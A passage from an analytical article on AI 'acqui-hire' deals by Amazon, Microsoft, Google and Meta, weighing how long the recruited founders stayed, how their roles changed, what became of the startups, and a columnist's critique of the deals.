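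Abbeel's job has since changed almost completely. In December 2025, around the time DeSantis took over, Amazon put him in charge of its large language models while he continued to work on robotics, according to the biographical article *Pieter Abbeel*. In July 2026, Amazon stopped developing most of its Nova models and moved the resources to Abbeel's team, Frontier Model Research, according to Constantin's (2026) *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*. The team had become Amazon's highest priority in AI, according to Li Jia's Chinese article *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI*.

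On 1 December 2026 the team released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work. Amazon's *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026) ranks it first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests that the company reports. On Amazon's own test of software engineering, Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100, compared with 58.6 for the best other open-weight model. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two leading closed models, scored much higher, at 85.3 and 80.8. Ergo is a respectable result for a company that had been retreating from the field.

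If Abbeel is the reason for that result, $400 million was a low price, though he had plenty of help from people already at Amazon. The company could hardly have planned this when it hired a robotics specialist for its warehouses. His case suggests that a buyer can profit from a recruit in ways it did not foresee, provided the recruit is still there when its needs change.

Abbeel also received computing power for his work, which Shazeer reportedly lost. That may help explain why Abbeel stayed and Shazeer left, but this compares only two people, and Abbeel does not seem to have said publicly why he stayed.

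### Staying in a different job

Suleyman has stayed longer than any other leader in the table, but he no longer does the job Microsoft hired him for. He joined on 19 March 2024 to run Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and its other consumer AI products, reporting directly to Nadella, according to Sina's Chinese account of the announcement, *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软*. By June 2026 Microsoft had moved him from Copilot to its foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products run on. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, named Charles Lamanna and Jacob Andreou as the executives running Copilot in October.

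Suleyman shares leadership even on the models. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) interviewed Ali Farhadi as head of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own frontier models. It is not clear how the two men divide the work.

Microsoft's deal is a complete success if the only measure is who is still employed. Someone who thinks Microsoft paid $650 million for a person to make Copilot popular could fairly call it a failure. Suleyman's new job may also be valuable. Farhadi described self-sufficiency in AI as a long-term mission for Microsoft, and a company that depends heavily on OpenAI's models may need someone to develop its own more than it needs another product manager. But if Suleyman's role has shrunk, keeping him is worth less to Microsoft than the 32 months suggest.

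Meta made a similar change after a 2025 deal that is not in the table. It bought into Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's venture fund to hire them both, and Gross left his job as chief executive of the AI startup Safe Superintelligence. About a year later, Gross was helping build Meta's AI infrastructure, and Friedman's role had changed more than once, according to Siegler. Both were still at Meta, but it wasn't clear that either was doing what the company had first wanted from him.

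### What happened to the startups

Character.AI's bankruptcy is the worst outcome known so far among these startups. The others mostly continued with fewer people and a new chief executive. Adept's head of engineering, Zach Brock, took charge of about 20 employees. Covariant's chief operating officer, Ted Stinson, became its leader. A whistleblower later called what remained of Covariant a "zombie" company, a charge that fits the common suspicion that such startups survive mainly on paper.

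OpenAI had agreed to buy the coding startup Windsurf for $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed in July 2025, reportedly because of a dispute with Microsoft over access to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the researchers, leaving most of the roughly 250 employees behind. People with vested shares were to receive cash. Those without them, many of whom had joined within the previous year, were to receive nothing, according to a report by The Information that Siegler quoted.

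After a weekend of public criticism, Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf. It let employees' shares vest early and gave shares to people who had none, so the remaining staff's payout came from the second buyer. Character.AI's employees were better protected at first, with two years of guaranteed payouts, but no company bought the whole business while it was still worth a lot.

Meta owns almost half of Scale, so it has a financial reason to care what happens to the company after hiring Wang away. If Scale collapsed, Meta would lose part of its investment, whereas Google lost only the use of a licence when Character.AI failed. Meta's stake also makes the deal's price a poor measure of what it paid for Wang, since the shares may keep some of their value if he leaves.

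### Siegler's case against the deals

In a June column responding to the news about Shazeer, Siegler argued that the first deals had produced poor results. At Microsoft, the consumer version of Copilot, redesigned to resemble Inflection's chatbot, had not succeeded, and Suleyman no longer ran it. Amazon had lost four of Adept's five founders and had gained one product of doubtful use from the deal. Google had lost Shazeer. Wang had produced models quickly at Meta, but some people there believed that the working methods he had brought from Scale were damaging the company.

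He offers one possible explanation, that the deals may not align "incentives very well". He doesn't develop it, but it is plausible, since money that a founder keeps even after leaving is no reason to stay.

After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, Siegler repeated the argument more strongly, calling Google's deal a "complete and total fail". This time he added that Google had reduced the value of its own licence by taking Shazeer and several of his best colleagues. He did not blame the deal for the suicides linked to the app, but he thought the loss of the founders had made its problems harder to handle.

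In his June column, Siegler wrote that Shazeer had left less than a year after the deal, but it was more than 22 months. His October column correctly says less than two years. He also thought that Covariant's team was "pretty much gone", but Amazon had put Abbeel in charge of its language models six months earlier. With these errors corrected, the first group of deals looks considerably better than he suggested.

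Part of what he wrote about Meta is also out of date. In June he described its new models as good but not yet at the frontier. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta launched an AI agent called Muse in September and that people downloaded it 2.5 million times in about two weeks. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, the first model from Wang's group that the company calls frontier-class. Mark Zuckerberg had recruited Wang after a phone call and a memo in which Wang advised him to rely on a few very good people and be willing to start from scratch. Meta expects to spend at least $130 billion on data centres and other investments in 2026, and it is far too early to know whether this will pay off. But the plan has so far produced what Zuckerberg asked for, and Wang is still at Meta.

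Siegler also judges the deals on whether the leader stayed, whether the buyer's products improved and whether the startup survived, and a deal can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suleyman stayed even though Copilot disappointed, and Gemini had improved by the time Shazeer left. Character.AI failed, but Google had no shares in it to lose. Judged only on whether people stayed, Siegler's argument is strong for Adept and Character.AI but weak for the rest.

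### What can be said for the buyers

Siegler concedes that such deals can be completed almost at once. If a full takeover had taken a year to get through merger review, and the founder had not started work until then, someone who left when Shazeer did, after 22 months, would have served only ten. In a field where a model is out of date within a year or so, those extra 12 months may be worth more than a longer stay that begins later. Speed is a better justification for the form of the deals than for their price, since an ordinary job offer would have been quicker still if the founder had been willing to abandon the investors.

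These deals also keep people from joining the buyer's rivals, and Windsurf is the clearest example. OpenAI had been about to get Windsurf's founders, and Meta was talking to them too, so Google gained people for its work on coding agents and kept them from two competitors. But the benefit can be brief. Two of Adept's founders were at Meta about a year after their deal, and Shazeer is now at OpenAI.

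A third reply is that a team may stay after its leader leaves. Szot and Silverthorn were still at Amazon when Luan left, and Google may have kept many of the 30 or so researchers who came with Shazeer. But no company has published how many people from these deals it still employs, and Amazon closed Luan's lab five months after he left. There is little evidence for this reply at present, but it could be important, especially for Microsoft, which hired most of Inflection's staff. It matters least for Nvidia, whose deal could succeed even if Groq's leaders left, provided that Groq's technology is really useful to Nvidia, as Siegler thinks it is.

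The later deals may also keep people better. The Information reported that Google's payment for Windsurf included several years of compensation for the staff who moved. If Google pays that money out gradually, it gives Mohan and his colleagues a reason to stay, as Disney's retention bonuses are meant to do for Character.AI's employees. The Windsurf group will not have been at Google for two years until July 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the change has helped.

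The most convincing reply is that leading AI researchers change jobs often, however they were hired. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and had joined Meta by August, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Prasad, who had not joined Amazon through a deal of this kind, left the company before Luan did. Dean and Vinyals left Google within weeks of Shazeer's departure. Given these moves, a stay of 20 or 22 months is short but not surprising, and it would be unfair to blame its shortness entirely on the licence-and-hire deal.

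But Meta could hire Metz without paying off his previous employer's investors, whereas Google bought out Character.AI's shareholders to get Shazeer. When a researcher hired in the ordinary way leaves after a year, the company loses only the researcher and perhaps a signing bonus.
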